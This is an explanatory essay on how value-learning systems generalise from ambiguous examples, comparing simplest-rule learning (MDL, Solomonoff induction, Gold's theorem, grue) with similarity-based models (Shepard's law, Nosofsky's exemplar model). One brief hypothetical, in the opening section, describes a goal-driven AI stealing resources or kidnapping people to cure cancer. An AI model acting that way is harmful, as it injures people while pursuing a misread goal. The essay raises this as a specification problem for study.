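# Simplest-rule and similarity-based generalisation in learning human values from ambiguous examples

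## Learning values from labelled examples

Value learning is the problem of getting a computer system to learn from data what people care about and act on it. The obvious alternative is to write the goal by hand, but such goals leave things out. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gives the example of a very capable system told to cure cancer. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects, though whoever set it surely meant to exclude both. Nobody can write a formal rule for recognising a cat in a video either, so programmers train a recogniser on examples instead. Soares considers whether the same approach could work for values.

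A value learner classifies outcomes, meaning states of the world that its actions might bring about, much as an image recogniser classifies pictures. It then optimises, searching for the action whose outcome scores highest on the learned concept, so a slight error in that concept is much more serious than it would be in image recognition. The system will also encounter outcomes unlike any in its training data, and may create some itself. It could judge them by the shortest rule that fits the examples, or it could accept only outcomes that resemble the examples people called good. These two methods can agree on every training case and still disagree on the first new one.

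### Cases, features and hypotheses

A positive example is a case labelled as belonging to the concept, and a negative example is one labelled as not belonging. Features, or attributes, are the properties the learner uses to describe each case. A hypothesis is a candidate concept that sorts all possible cases, including unseen ones, into members and non-members. The learner rejects the hypotheses that conflict with the labels and has to choose among the rest.

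*Evaluation and Selection of Biases*, an article on machine learning, gives the example of learning the concept "blocks that are stable on a table". The learner can perceive a block's size, colour and shape, but does not know that only shape determines stability.

If each feature has two values, so that a block is large or small, red or blue, and a cube or a ball, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of block. A concept includes or excludes each kind, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible concepts. In general, n two-valued features give 2^n possible cases and 2^(2^n) possible concepts.

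Now a teacher shows the learner a large red cube, which is stable, and a small blue ball, which is not. Each label halves the number of remaining concepts, from 256 to 128 and then to 64. "Cubes", "red blocks" and "large blocks" are all among the 64. Half of the 64 include small red balls and half exclude them, and the same is true for each of the other five kinds of block the learner has not seen. More labels do not help with the kinds still unlabelled. Even after seven of the eight kinds are labelled, two concepts remain that differ on the eighth, so a learner with no preference among concepts cannot infer the label of any kind it has not seen.

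The general result is called the no-free-lunch theorem. *7.6 Limitations*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook on artint.info, states that for any training set and any two predictors, the number of functions fitting the data for which the first predictor does better on unseen cases equals the number for which the second does better. If all those functions are equally likely to be the true one, no predictor does better than any other, including random guessing. Learning works in practice because some of those functions are more likely than others.

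The number of possible concepts grows very quickly with the number of attributes. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* gives the example of forty yes/no attributes, which describe each case in five bytes. They allow 2^40 possible cases, about 1.1 trillion, and 2^(2^40) possible concepts, a number with some 331 billion digits. To identify one concept from labels alone, a learner would have to see the label of every case. A real outcome, such as a patient's recovery or a city's new bus network, takes far more than five bytes to describe.

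So the choice between hypotheses must depend mostly on something other than the data. This is called inductive bias, and it is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. A bias can be a restriction on which hypotheses the learner may consider. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, in which the concept is "good days for tennis" and four attributes (sky, temperature, humidity, wind) give 24 kinds of day. That allows 16,777,216 concepts. If the learner may use only rules that fix an attribute or leave it open, such as "warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind", there are only 109, counting the rule that no day is good. Seven well-chosen examples could then be enough to find the right one. With forty two-valued attributes, 64 examples could be enough. But rules of this kind can't express "sunny or warm",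 so a learner restricted to them can never learn that concept, however many days it sees.

A neural network is a program that adjusts a large set of numerical weights until its outputs match the labels. It has a bias even though nobody specifies it explicitly. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, pointed out that the starting weights, the encoding of the inputs and the training procedure all affect the result, so two networks can agree on all the training cases and differ completely on new inputs.

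Philosophers call the gap between data and conclusion underdetermination, and some have argued from it that every learning algorithm must contain value judgements. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, finds some of these arguments too quick, since designers often have good epistemic reasons for their choices, but accepts that putting those reasons into practice also involves judgements of other kinds.

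### When labels fit more than one concept

The block example is too small to show how two sensible people could read the same labels differently, so the next example uses numbers. It comes from *Conservative concept boundary*, a page by Yudkowsky on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend). Someone has a concept of numbers in mind and labels 3, 5, 13 and 19 as inside it and 4, 14 and 28 as outside it.

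Four hypotheses deserve a look: all odd numbers, odd numbers from 3 to 19, primes from 3 to 19, and only the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19. All of them fit. The four positive examples are odd, prime and within the range, and of course they are on the list of themselves. The three negative examples are even, which is enough to exclude them under every one of the four. On numbers without a label the hypotheses come apart:

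| Hypothesis | 7 | 9 | 21 | 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | in | in | in | in |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | in | in | out | out |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | in | out | out | out |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | out | out | out | out |

Each hypothesis in the table is a subset of the one above it. The list has four members, the primes seven, the bounded odd numbers nine, and the odd numbers infinitely many. The labels cannot distinguish between these hypotheses, because the person never labelled an odd number "out". Each of the seven labelled numbers is both odd and prime or neither. These features are therefore confounded, meaning that they always occur together in the training data, so the labels cannot show which one matters.

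In value learning, the positive examples correspond to outcomes that people have looked at and approved, and 999 corresponds to an outcome far from any of them that a powerful system could still produce.

Ambiguous data are labelled examples that fit two or more plausible hypotheses which disagree on cases that matter. The definition would be useless without the word "plausible", because there are so many possible concepts that any incomplete data fit a vast number of hypotheses, nearly all of them arbitrary lists that no person would have in mind. Dreyfus and Dreyfus make a related point about the "continue this sequence" puzzles in intelligence tests, which have more than one possible answer and work only because most people share a sense of which answer is simple and reasonable.

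Which cases matter can change after training. If two hypotheses differ only on cases that nobody will meet or bring about, the difference is harmless. But a system that optimises widens the range of cases it can bring about, so a disagreement that had no effect in training may have one later. The people who choose the examples may not know that the disagreement exists. Soares warns that a training set can cover every relevant dimension its makers think of and still miss one.

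Ambiguity is easy to confuse with label noise, where some labels are wrong, for example because the person meant to mark 4 as out and slipped. Noise tends to leave a strict learner with too few hypotheses, while ambiguity leaves it with too many. Version-space learning keeps every hypothesis consistent with the labels, and according to a page on the method at artint.info, a single misclassified example can mean that no hypothesis fits. Asking ten people to label the same seven numbers again would expose a slip, but it would not rule out any of the four readings.

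A vague concept has borderline cases for which even the person who holds the concept has no definite answer. Whether a blunt remark was unkind may be one such case. Ambiguity can arise even when the concept is sharp. The person with the numbers in mind could immediately say whether 9 belongs, but has not yet done so.

A system may also train on one population of cases and work on another. This shift often reveals an ambiguity that was already in the labels. Suppose a learner settled on "all odd numbers" when the person meant the primes. It would make no mistakes as long as it met only even numbers and the four positive examples, but it would misclassify 9. If the person had meant all odd numbers, the shift would have done no harm.

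### The tank classifier

In the best-known parable about ambiguous data, an army wants a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. Researchers photograph woods with and without tanks, train the network on half of the pictures and test it on the other half, and it gets every one right. On new photographs it does no better than chance. Eventually someone notices that the pictures with tanks and those without were taken on different days, one sunny and one cloudy, and that the network has learned to recognise the weather. Testing on the held-out pictures could not have caught this, since they came from the same two days.

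The tank story is doubtful as history, and its versions disagree even on the weather. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in an early printed telling, put the tanks in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. Soares cites them for the story but reverses the weather. Yudkowsky's version, reprinted at Read the Sequences, also reverses it and includes the caution that the parable "might or might not be fact". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on gwern.net, collects many more variants. In some, the network has to separate American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood cutouts. In others, the giveaway is the angle of the shadows, or two rolls of film developed differently.

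Nobody has produced a record of the failure. Dreyfus and Dreyfus called the story a "legend", but a book by Hubert Dreyfus from the same year repeats it almost word for word without calling it one, as Kaufman (2015) noticed in *Detecting Tanks*.

The tank story most likely began with a question after a talk. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, posted on the discussion page *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had heard a speaker show how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim. He does not mention anyone checking this explanation.

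The gwern.net essay conjectures that the talk described the work behind *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964), which applied a two-level statistical classifier to finding targets in aerial photographs. The evidence for this link is circumstantial. If the conjecture is right, the legend is rather unfair to Kanal and Randall, because a 1962 report on related work, co-written by Kanal, describes an image-processing step that removes absolute brightness. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which may be why no rebuttal ever appeared.

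The page with Fredkin's email also describes a case its author saw first-hand. The author taught a dog to roll over, sitting on the floor with it for two sessions. For the next session, the author sat in a chair. On the command, the dog shuffled to the right, crashed into a wall and fell over. The author thought it had learned to point its head at the trainer's lap and shuffle right until it flipped. On the floor, this had earned the same food as rolling over.

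Like the dog, any learner with ambiguous data has to settle on some interpretation of it. Simplest-rule generalisation classifies a new case using whichever hypothesis has the shortest description among those that fit the labels. For the seven numbers, that hypothesis is plausibly "all odd numbers", which includes 999. Similarity-based generalisation classifies a new case by how closely it resembles the labelled examples, especially the positive ones. If similarity means closeness on the number line, this method excludes 999.

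## Choosing the simplest rule that fits

A simplest-rule learner discards every hypothesis that contradicts a label and chooses the remaining one with the shortest description. Descriptions are written in a fixed language, a code that represents hypotheses as strings of zeros and ones, and L(h) is the length in bits of the shortest string for hypothesis h. No string in the code may be the beginning of another, so it is clear where each description ends. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) recall in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that this condition implies Kraft's inequality, which states that the values of 2^(-L(h)) for all the hypotheses add up to at most 1. The learner can therefore use these values as prior probabilities, the weights it gives to hypotheses before it sees any labels, and each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's weight.

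If people sometimes mislabel cases, a learner that discards a hypothesis over one wrong label may reject the right one. The minimum description length principle (MDL) can keep a hypothesis that gets some labels wrong. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* sets out the basic version, in which the learner picks the hypothesis h that minimises L(h) + L(D|h). L(h) is the length of the rule, and L(D|h) is the number of bits needed to describe the data D with the help of h. Yang and colleagues explain this with a sender and a receiver who both have the cases, though only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a rule and then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the labels. A rule that fits perfectly needs no corrections, so L(D|h) is zero and only the length of the rule counts.

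### The number example in bits

In the number example from Arbital, the person labelled 3, 5, 13 and 19 "in" and 4, 14 and 28 "out". Suppose, arbitrarily, that "odd" takes 4 bits to describe and "prime" takes 8. A bound takes 7 bits, which are enough to name any number up to 100. There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four numbers from the first hundred, so singling out one of them takes about 22 bits. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* also measures the description length of a selection of items by the logarithm of the number of possible selections.

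| Hypothesis | Cost in bits | Weight relative to "all odd numbers" | 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 4 | 1 | in |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 4 + 7 + 7 = 18 | 1/16,384 | out |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 8 + 7 + 7 = 22 | 1/262,144 | out |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 22 | 1/262,144 | out |

"All odd numbers" is the shortest rule by a wide margin, so the learner accepts 999. It is shorter than "odd numbers from 3 to 19" under any code that uses bits for conditions, because the longer rule is the same rule plus two conditions. The choice between "odd" and "prime" depends more on how many bits the code assigns to each word. "All primes", with no bounds, also fits the labels and takes 8 bits. If "prime" took only 3 bits, the learner would choose "all primes" and reject 999, which is 27 × 37. But it would then accept 997, which is prime and about as far from the examples.

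The sender could also transmit the seven labels without a rule, using one bit each, or seven in total. "All odd numbers" is the only hypothesis in the table that takes fewer bits. If the person had mistakenly marked 4 as in, "odd" would need a correction of about 3 bits, enough to identify one label out of seven, and would only tie with the raw labels. With fifty labels and one mistake, the rule and its correction would take about 10 bits, compared with 50 for the raw labels. MDL can tolerate mistakes only when it has a reasonable amount of data.

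### Why more of the same examples do not help

Further examples that fit both "odd" and "the primes from 3 to 19" do not reduce the lead of "odd", even if the person meant the primes. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a hypothesis after training is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gives to the data. Here the data are only labels for given cases, so a hypothesis that fits gives them probability 1, and one that fails gives them probability 0. If two hypotheses both fit, the ratio between their weights is therefore the same as before training.

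Suppose the person goes on to label 7, 11 and 17 as in and 6, 8 and 10 as out. Every prime from 3 to 19 now has a positive label. "Odd" still takes 4 bits and "primes from 3 to 19" still takes 22, while the list grows to seven numbers and about 34 bits. "Odd" is therefore still the simplest rule that fits, and a million more labels on even numbers wouldn't change that.

This result depends on treating the cases as given. Yang and colleagues make this assumption when they measure description length, so their learner has to predict only the labels, not the inputs. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same assumption. If the person had instead drawn the positive examples from the concept, each example would favour smaller hypotheses that contain it, an effect called the size principle.

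The learner does abandon "odd" when an odd number is labelled "out". Using the bit lengths above, labelling 21 as out moves the learner to "all primes", at 8 bits. Then labelling 23 as out moves it to "odd numbers up to 19", at 11 bits, which includes 9. Then labelling 9 as out moves it to "primes up to 19", at 15 bits, which still includes 2. The learner moves to a longer rule only when a label forces it to, and it picks the shortest one that fits. So the person has to know in advance which wrong cases to rule out.

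### Learning from positive examples alone

Without the negative examples 4, 14 and 28, a simplest-rule learner does worse. It would choose "every number is in", which fits the four positive examples and takes perhaps a single bit to describe. Similarly, a simplest-rule learner that saw only outcomes people approved of would conclude that they approve of everything.

In 1967 E. Mark Gold, partly interested in how children learn to speak, asked what a learner could achieve with positive examples alone. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the work that followed. In Gold's model, a language is a set of strings, though the model also works for sets of numbers. The learner receives members of the set one at a time, in any order and with any repeats, as long as every member eventually appears. After each example it guesses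 the set. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and stays the same, even if it never detects this. Gold showed that no learner can succeed on every set in a class that contains all the finite sets and at least one infinite set.

Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a short proof that, given only examples of a set's members, no learner can identify every set in a collection made up of an endless chain of growing sets and their union. Take the sets {3}, {3, 5}, {3, 5, 7} and so on, together with the set of all odd numbers from 3 upwards. A teacher repeats 3 until the learner guesses {3}, then adds 5 until it guesses {3, 5}, then adds 7. If the learner at some point jumps to the infinite set and stays there, the teacher can keep repeating the numbers already shown. The right answer is then a finite set, but no example will ever contradict the learner's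 guess. If the learner never jumps, the teacher keeps adding numbers until every odd number from 3 upwards has appeared, and the learner never settles on the infinite set, which is now the right answer. A learner that gets stuck on an earlier finite set also fails.

The proof covers every possible learner, so a built-in preference for simpler hypotheses does not get around the theorem, as Johnson points out against writers who thought it would. Explicit negative examples do get around it, and with them simplest-rule learning is guaranteed to reach the right hypothesis. The learner lists the hypotheses from shortest to longest and always guesses the first one that fits all the labels so far. Only finitely many hypotheses come before the right one, and each is wrong about some case, so the learner drops it once that case is labelled. This is a version of what Gold called identification by enumeration,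 but it requires every case to be labelled eventually.

A learner that sees only positive examples will eventually discover that a guess is too small, because an example will fall outside it. But *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out that no example will ever contradict a guess that contains the whole right answer and more. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out when a learner can avoid this problem. Each set in the class must have a "telltale", a finite group of its members that no proper subset of it in the class also contains. Once the telltale has appeared in the examples, the learner can guess that set without the risk of choosing one that is too large.

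Each of the four hypotheses in the table has a telltale. For "all odd numbers" it can be 21, because none of the three smaller sets contains that number. For "odd numbers from 3 to 19" it can be 9, and for "primes from 3 to 19" it can be 7. Given 3, 5, 13 and 19, a learner that waits for telltales would guess only those four numbers, the opposite of what the simplest-rule learner does. In Gold's endless chain, the infinite set has no telltale, because any finite group of odd numbers also fits inside one of the finite sets. Even when telltales exist, the learner must have some way of finding them, as *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) stresses.

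Linguists and computer scientists have proposed a similar general rule, the subset principle, which is to guess the smallest set that fits the examples. Lange and colleagues warn that this rule is hard to follow, because for some classes of sets, every learner that succeeds must sometimes guess too large a set along the way. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes a looser definition of success from Charikar and colleagues, under which the learner may output a short list of candidates and succeeds if the right one is on it. This would be useful where a person can choose from the list.

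Gold's theorem is easy to overstate. Johnson argues that it has little to do with how children learn to speak, because it requires success on every possible stream of examples, including perverse ones that no child would hear. It also sets no time limit and requires the learner to find exactly the right set, though a close approximation would be enough for most purposes. Simplest-rule learning from positive examples fails under much more ordinary conditions, on the first example and without a malicious teacher.

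### Short in one language, long in another

So far "odd" has counted as a simple rule because the list of complexity scores gave it a low score. The philosopher Nelson Goodman devised a puzzle that shows how much depends on how these scores are assigned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes his version, in which something is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time t and it is green, or nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and if t is in the future, they are all grue too. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they make different predictions about the next emerald first examined after t.

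Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words you start with. If you start with "green" and "blue", you need a clause about time to define "grue". But suppose someone grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen", which describes things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. They would need a clause about time to define "green", as things that are grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise.

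The same trick works on the number example. Call a number "oddish" if it is odd and at most 100, or even and above 100, and call all other numbers "evenish". The seven labels fit "oddish" just as well as "odd", but 999 is not oddish. In a language with 4-bit words for odd and even, "oddish" takes 4 + 4 + 7 = 15 bits. In a language with 4-bit words for oddish and evenish, "odd" takes 15 bits. Given the same data, simplest-rule learners using these two languages would give opposite answers about 999.

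The shortest rule and the most natural one can differ. When people call "odd" simpler than "oddish", they mean that the category comes more naturally to them. It will also have the shorter description only if the code has short names for the categories people use. A designer who chooses the code therefore partly decides how the learner will generalise, perhaps without noticing. Whether human values have a short description in any language is a separate question.

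A partial way out is to use a universal language, one in which it is possible to write any computer program. Given two such languages A and B, one can write in A an interpreter for B, a program that reads descriptions in B and carries them out. If the interpreter is c bits long, then

L_A(h) ≤ L_B(h) + c

for every hypothesis h. The constant c depends on the two languages but not on the hypothesis. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* gives the corresponding result for MDL: all universal codes of the rule-plus-corrections kind reach the same minimum length, up to an additive constant.

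The constant is negligible over a very long message. If a rule compresses a billion labels, a few thousand extra bits don't affect whether it is worth using. But the learner in the number example has to rank two rules that both fit, and "odd" and "oddish" are only 11 bits apart. Their order could flip if the interpreter is longer than that, and real interpreters are usually much longer. With few examples, many rules still fit, and the constant can determine which one the learner chooses. More labels help only if they eliminate rules, because the difference in length between two rules that both keep fitting never shrinks.

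### Solomonoff's version

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prediction method that takes the preference for short descriptions to its limit. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes his starting point as the question of how likely a universal computer is to print a given string when it is fed randomly chosen programs. If coin flips supply the bits, a particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(-L), so strings with short programs are more likely. To predict what comes next, the method combines the predictions of every program whose output matches the data so far, weighting each program by this probability.

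Solomonoff's learner therefore never settles on a single rule. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which defends the method, describes it as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits with Occam's preference for the simplest. Short programs still get most of the weight. If "all primes" and the four hypotheses in the table were the only candidates, the probability that 999 is included would be about 94 per cent.

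Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof of a limit on how badly this method can predict. A predictor's log loss is -log2(p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to what then happened, so a fifty-fifty guess always has a loss of 1 bit. A predictor that averages over many others loses at most -log2(w) bits more in total than any one of them, where w is the weight it gave that one at the start. If w is 2^(-L), where L is the length in bits of the rule's description, the limit is L bits. So if the true rule takes 22 bits to describe, the learner's total extra loss over an endless sequence is at most 22 bits. But it could lose all 22 bits on one confident mistake, and if the system acts on its predictions, a single mistake may be enough to cause serious harm.

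No computer can run the full method. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by choosing, at each step, an outcome to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence, so no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg is sceptical of the claim by Solomonoff's later admirers that his approach solves the problem of induction, and notes that even the assumption that nature follows computable patterns is substantive.

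### The case for short rules

The best argument for short rules is that there are few of them. By Kraft's inequality, at most 16 rules can have descriptions of 4 bits or fewer. A bad rule, meaning one that is wrong about at least a tenth of all cases, has at most about a 1 in 38,000 chance of passing a test on 100 randomly chosen cases. Even if all 16 short rules were bad, the chance that any of them would pass is less than 1 in 2,000. So a 4-bit rule that fits 100 random cases is very probably a good one. At 22 bits there is room for about four million rules, and more than a hundred bad ones could be expected to pass the same test by luck. It would take about 220 cases to get the same assurance. The argument does not depend on the world being simple, and it works in any description language, provided that the designer fixes the language before looking at the data.

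Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that description length also matters for neural networks. They train a network on a growing share of the data, count the bits it takes to encode each next batch of labels, and subtract the bits that the fully trained network would need. The difference is a stand-in for the network's description length. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of labelled pictures, it correlated at 0.9 or higher with the gap between performance on training pictures and on new ones. They acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether Occam's razor applies to networks large enough to memorise their training data.

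The counting argument needs the test cases to be a random sample of the cases the rule will later be applied to. The seven numbers were not a random sample, since they included no odd number outside the concept. If the person had meant the primes from 3 to 19 and labelled seven random numbers between 1 and 100, "odd" would have fitted all seven labels only about 2 per cent of the time, so random sampling would probably have exposed the error. But nobody can draw a random sample of the outcomes that a powerful optimiser might bring about. The optimiser also doesn't pick outcomes at random. It picks the one that scores highest, and a rule that is right about 99 per cent of ordinary cases may be wrong about that one.

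Another defence of "all emeralds are green" doesn't depend on vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two policies. One predicts green until a blue emerald turns up, then switches to the version of "grue" in which the change from green to blue happens at that point. The other always predicts that the next emerald will be blue. If the emeralds are either all green or grue for some time t, the first policy always reaches the truth, whereas the second never does if they are all green. A speaker of the grue language would have to agree, since the argument compares sequences of observations, not words. But the argument depends on which sequences are possible, and the encyclopedia cites versions of the puzzle in which the same reasoning favours grue.

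This defence also assumes that the learner can recover from a wrong guess. The first policy may be wrong about one emerald, but after that it is always right. A system that takes "all odd numbers" as its goal may not be corrected until after it has produced 999.

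## Judging by similarity to the positive examples

A learner can also decide about 999 without choosing a rule. It stores the labelled numbers, measures how far 999 is from each, and accepts it only if it is close to the ones marked "in". Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*, describe someone who is bitten by a stranger's German Shepherd. The person becomes anxious around other large dogs but stays comfortable with the neighbour's chihuahua, without needing to work out a rule about which dogs bite. Using similarity this way requires choosing how to measure distance and how fast confidence should fall as distance grows.

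### Shepard's law

In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987), the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that the fall is exponential. If d is the distance between two things, the probability that a person or animal will extend a learned response from one to the other is approximately

g(d) = e^(-d)

where e is about 2.718. Every extra unit of distance multiplies the probability by about 0.37, so it is 0.37 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and less than 0.01 at distance 5.

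These are distances on a psychological map. Shepard built such maps from people's judgements using multidimensional scaling, which places items close together if people find them similar or confuse them. The technique assumes that similarity falls with distance on the map, but it doesn't assume a particular shape for the curve, so only the exponential shape is a finding.

*Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, by Shepard and Kannappan, summarises Shepard's explanation for the shape. An animal eats a berry and finds it good. The berry presumably belongs to some kind of thing that is good to eat, and that kind takes up a region of the map, but the animal doesn't know the region's size or edges. On a map with one dimension, the region is a stretch of some length s. The stretch can start anywhere in a range of length s and still cover the first berry, but only in a range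 of length s - d if it must also cover a second berry at distance d. For a given s, the second berry is therefore good with probability (s - d)/s, or zero if s is less than d. Averaging over all the stretches that cover the first berry gives exactly e^(-d) if the prior weight of each length is proportional to e^(-s). Shepard and Kannappan report that any reasonable choice of weights gives roughly the same curve.

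The early evidence came from small sets of artificial items such as geometric shapes, colours, speech sounds and Morse code signals. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports that bees also follow the law when they generalise about distance and direction from a landmark. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger test with photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. The researchers asked 2,406 people questions such as how likely one animal is to have a made-up enzyme if another animal has it, and used 214,200 existing ratings of similarity. An exponential curve correlated with the judgements at 0.96 on average, after a correction for noise.

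Similarity ratings correlated with the enzyme answers at 0.71 for animals but only 0.36 for vegetables. Some of that gap may be noise, since each pair of pictures received only about nine ratings. People may also use more than overall resemblance when they guess at a hidden property.

An exponential curve does not always fit best. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) tested whether people's ways of describing some abstract tangram figures carried over to others. They carried over less as the figures became less alike, and a quadratic curve fitted this decline slightly better than an exponential one. The two curves are hard to tell apart over the short distances that experiments cover, but they differ greatly at longer distances, where a value learner would need to know which one is right.

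### The generalised context model

Shepard's law relates one new case to one old one. Robert Nosofsky's generalised context model (1986), which builds on an earlier model by Medin and Schaffer, extends the idea to a whole set of labelled examples. Nosofsky explains in *The generalized context model* (2012) that his model assumes people store individual examples of a category and classify a new object by its similarity to them. On this view, someone's category of birds consists of remembered birds, without a definition.

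The model first measures the distance between the new case x and a stored example y, giving each feature i a weight w_i:

d(x, y) = w_1|x_1 - y_1| + w_2|x_2 - y_2| + ...

This version suits features that people can attend to separately, such as size and shape. For features that blend into a single impression, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, Nosofsky uses straight-line distance. The model then converts each distance into a similarity,

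s(x, y) = e^(-d(x, y))

and adds up the similarities to all the positive examples, P(x), and to all the negative ones, N(x). The probability that x belongs to the concept is the positive share of the total:

P(x) / (P(x) + N(x))

In the number example, the person labelled 3, 5, 13 and 19 "in" and 4, 14 and 28 "out". Suppose the learner records each number's size and whether it is odd or even. Let the distance between two numbers be the gap between them divided by 5, plus 2 if one is odd and the other even. Both weights are arbitrary.

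For 21, the closest positive example is 19. They are 2 apart and both odd, so the distance is 0.4 and the similarity is e^(-0.4), or 0.67. The similarities to 13, 5 and 3 are 0.20, 0.04 and 0.03, so the positive sum is 0.94. The negative examples 14 and 28 are each 7 away from 21, but the penalty for being even raises their distances to 3.4. They contribute only 0.03 each, and 4 adds less than 0.01, so the negative sum is 0.07. The positive share is 0.93, so the learner accepts 21.

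| Number | Similarity to positives | Similarity to negatives | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.51 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 1.34 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| 21 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 999 | about 10^(-85) | about 7 × 10^(-86) | 0.62 |

The learner rejects 6, mainly because 4 is close and also even. If the learner had the same labels but did not record whether numbers are odd or even, 6 would be very near 5 and fairly near 3. Its positive share would rise to 0.66, and the learner would accept it.

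### Relative and absolute similarity

In the last row of the table, the positive share for 999 is 0.62, so the model accepts it. This is surprising because a method that judges by resemblance should reject 999.

This happens because the share is a ratio. The number 999 is so unlike all seven examples that its total similarity to the positives is only 10⁻⁸⁵, but its similarity to the negatives is smaller still. The share is the first number divided by the sum of both, so it can be high even when both are tiny. Beyond 28, each step away from the examples shrinks every similarity by the same factor, apart from the penalty for odd against even, so every odd number above 28 has a share of 0.62 and every even number above 28 has a share of 0.03. Far from the data, the model therefore sorts numbers exactly as "all odd numbers" does. The number -999, which is below all the examples, has an even higher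 share of 0.94, slightly above the share for 7.

Whether the learner accepts these remote cases depends on the weight given to odd against even. If it were 1 instead of 2, the share for 999 would be 0.37 and the learner would reject it, but only because the largest labelled number, 28, is a negative example. The result also depends on the shape of the curve. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) reports that Nosofsky's model uses a Gaussian curve, e^(-d²), for features that blend together. The paper ran its own analysis with both curves because the right one depends on the material. In the number example, the Gaussian curve would make the learner almost certain that 999 belongs, because the distance is 196.0 to 19 and 196.2 to 28, and squaring the distances greatly widens that gap.

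Nearest-neighbour classifiers, a standard tool in machine learning, behave the same way. The basic version gives each new case the label of the closest example, so it accepts 999 because 19 is closer than 28 by 0.2. It has worked well on ordinary data, and Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that with enough examples its error rate is at most twice the lowest that any classifier could achieve. But their proof assumes that new cases come from the same population as the examples, and the basic method assigns a label no matter how far away the nearest example is.

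To reject 999 for being remote, the learner has to require that P(x) itself, the absolute similarity to the positive examples, exceed some threshold. Nosofsky used a sum of this kind for a different task in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, where he proposed that people recognise an object as one they have seen before when its total similarity to everything in memory is high enough.

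One way to set the threshold is to make it just low enough that each positive example would pass on its similarity to the other three. The lowest of these similarities is 0.40, for 19. With a threshold of 0.4, the only positive whole numbers the learner accepts are the odd ones up to 25, and raising the threshold to 1 lowers that limit to 19. In both cases the learner rejects 999 and accepts 9, and accepting 9 is a mistake if the person meant the primes.

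One-class classifiers build the same caution into their training. They learn from positive examples alone and draw a boundary around them, whereas a simplest-rule learner given only positive examples concludes that everything belongs. Tax and Duin's support vector data description, for example, finds the smallest sphere that holds the positive examples. If the two features of each number are coordinates on a plane, with odd and even 2 units apart, the sphere is a circle centred at 11 among the odd numbers, and it contains only the odd numbers from 3 to 19. This kind of boundary would also exclude a good outcome that nobody thought of when choosing the examples, such as a cure that works in an unfamiliar way.

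### Which features count

These verdicts all depend on which features the learner records and how much weight it gives each one. Nelson Goodman, who devised the "grue" puzzle, argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar is uninformative until one specifies in what respect. In his example of luggage at an airport check-in, an onlooker may sort the bags by shape and colour, but the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. Similarly, the future will resemble the past in some respects and not in others, so it does not help to say only that it will resemble the past.

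Satosi Watanabe proved that counting every respect equally, to avoid choosing among them, makes all pairs of different things equally similar. His result is called the "ugly duckling theorem" because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

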